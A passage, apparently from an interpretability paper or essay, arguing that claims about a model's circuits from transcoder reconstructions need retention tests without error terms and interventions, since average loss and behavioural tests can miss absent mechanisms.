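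Claims that a mechanism is absent, such as the one Mao and colleagues made about their smallest model, depend much more on retention. The retention test has to leave out the error terms and cover the task in question. Even then, high retention makes a missed circuit less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the transcoders may have produced the same answers through a different mechanism.

Anyone claiming to understand the model completely must show that it retains every ability the claim covers when it runs on dictionary reconstructions at every layer and token, without error terms. They must also explain attention. Average loss can't support such a claim, since a large model might lose most of its circuits and still predict common tokens well. Behavioural tests can't fully support it either. The toy transcoder gave the right answer on every possible input despite missing a step, which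 only an intervention between the two layers would have exposed.
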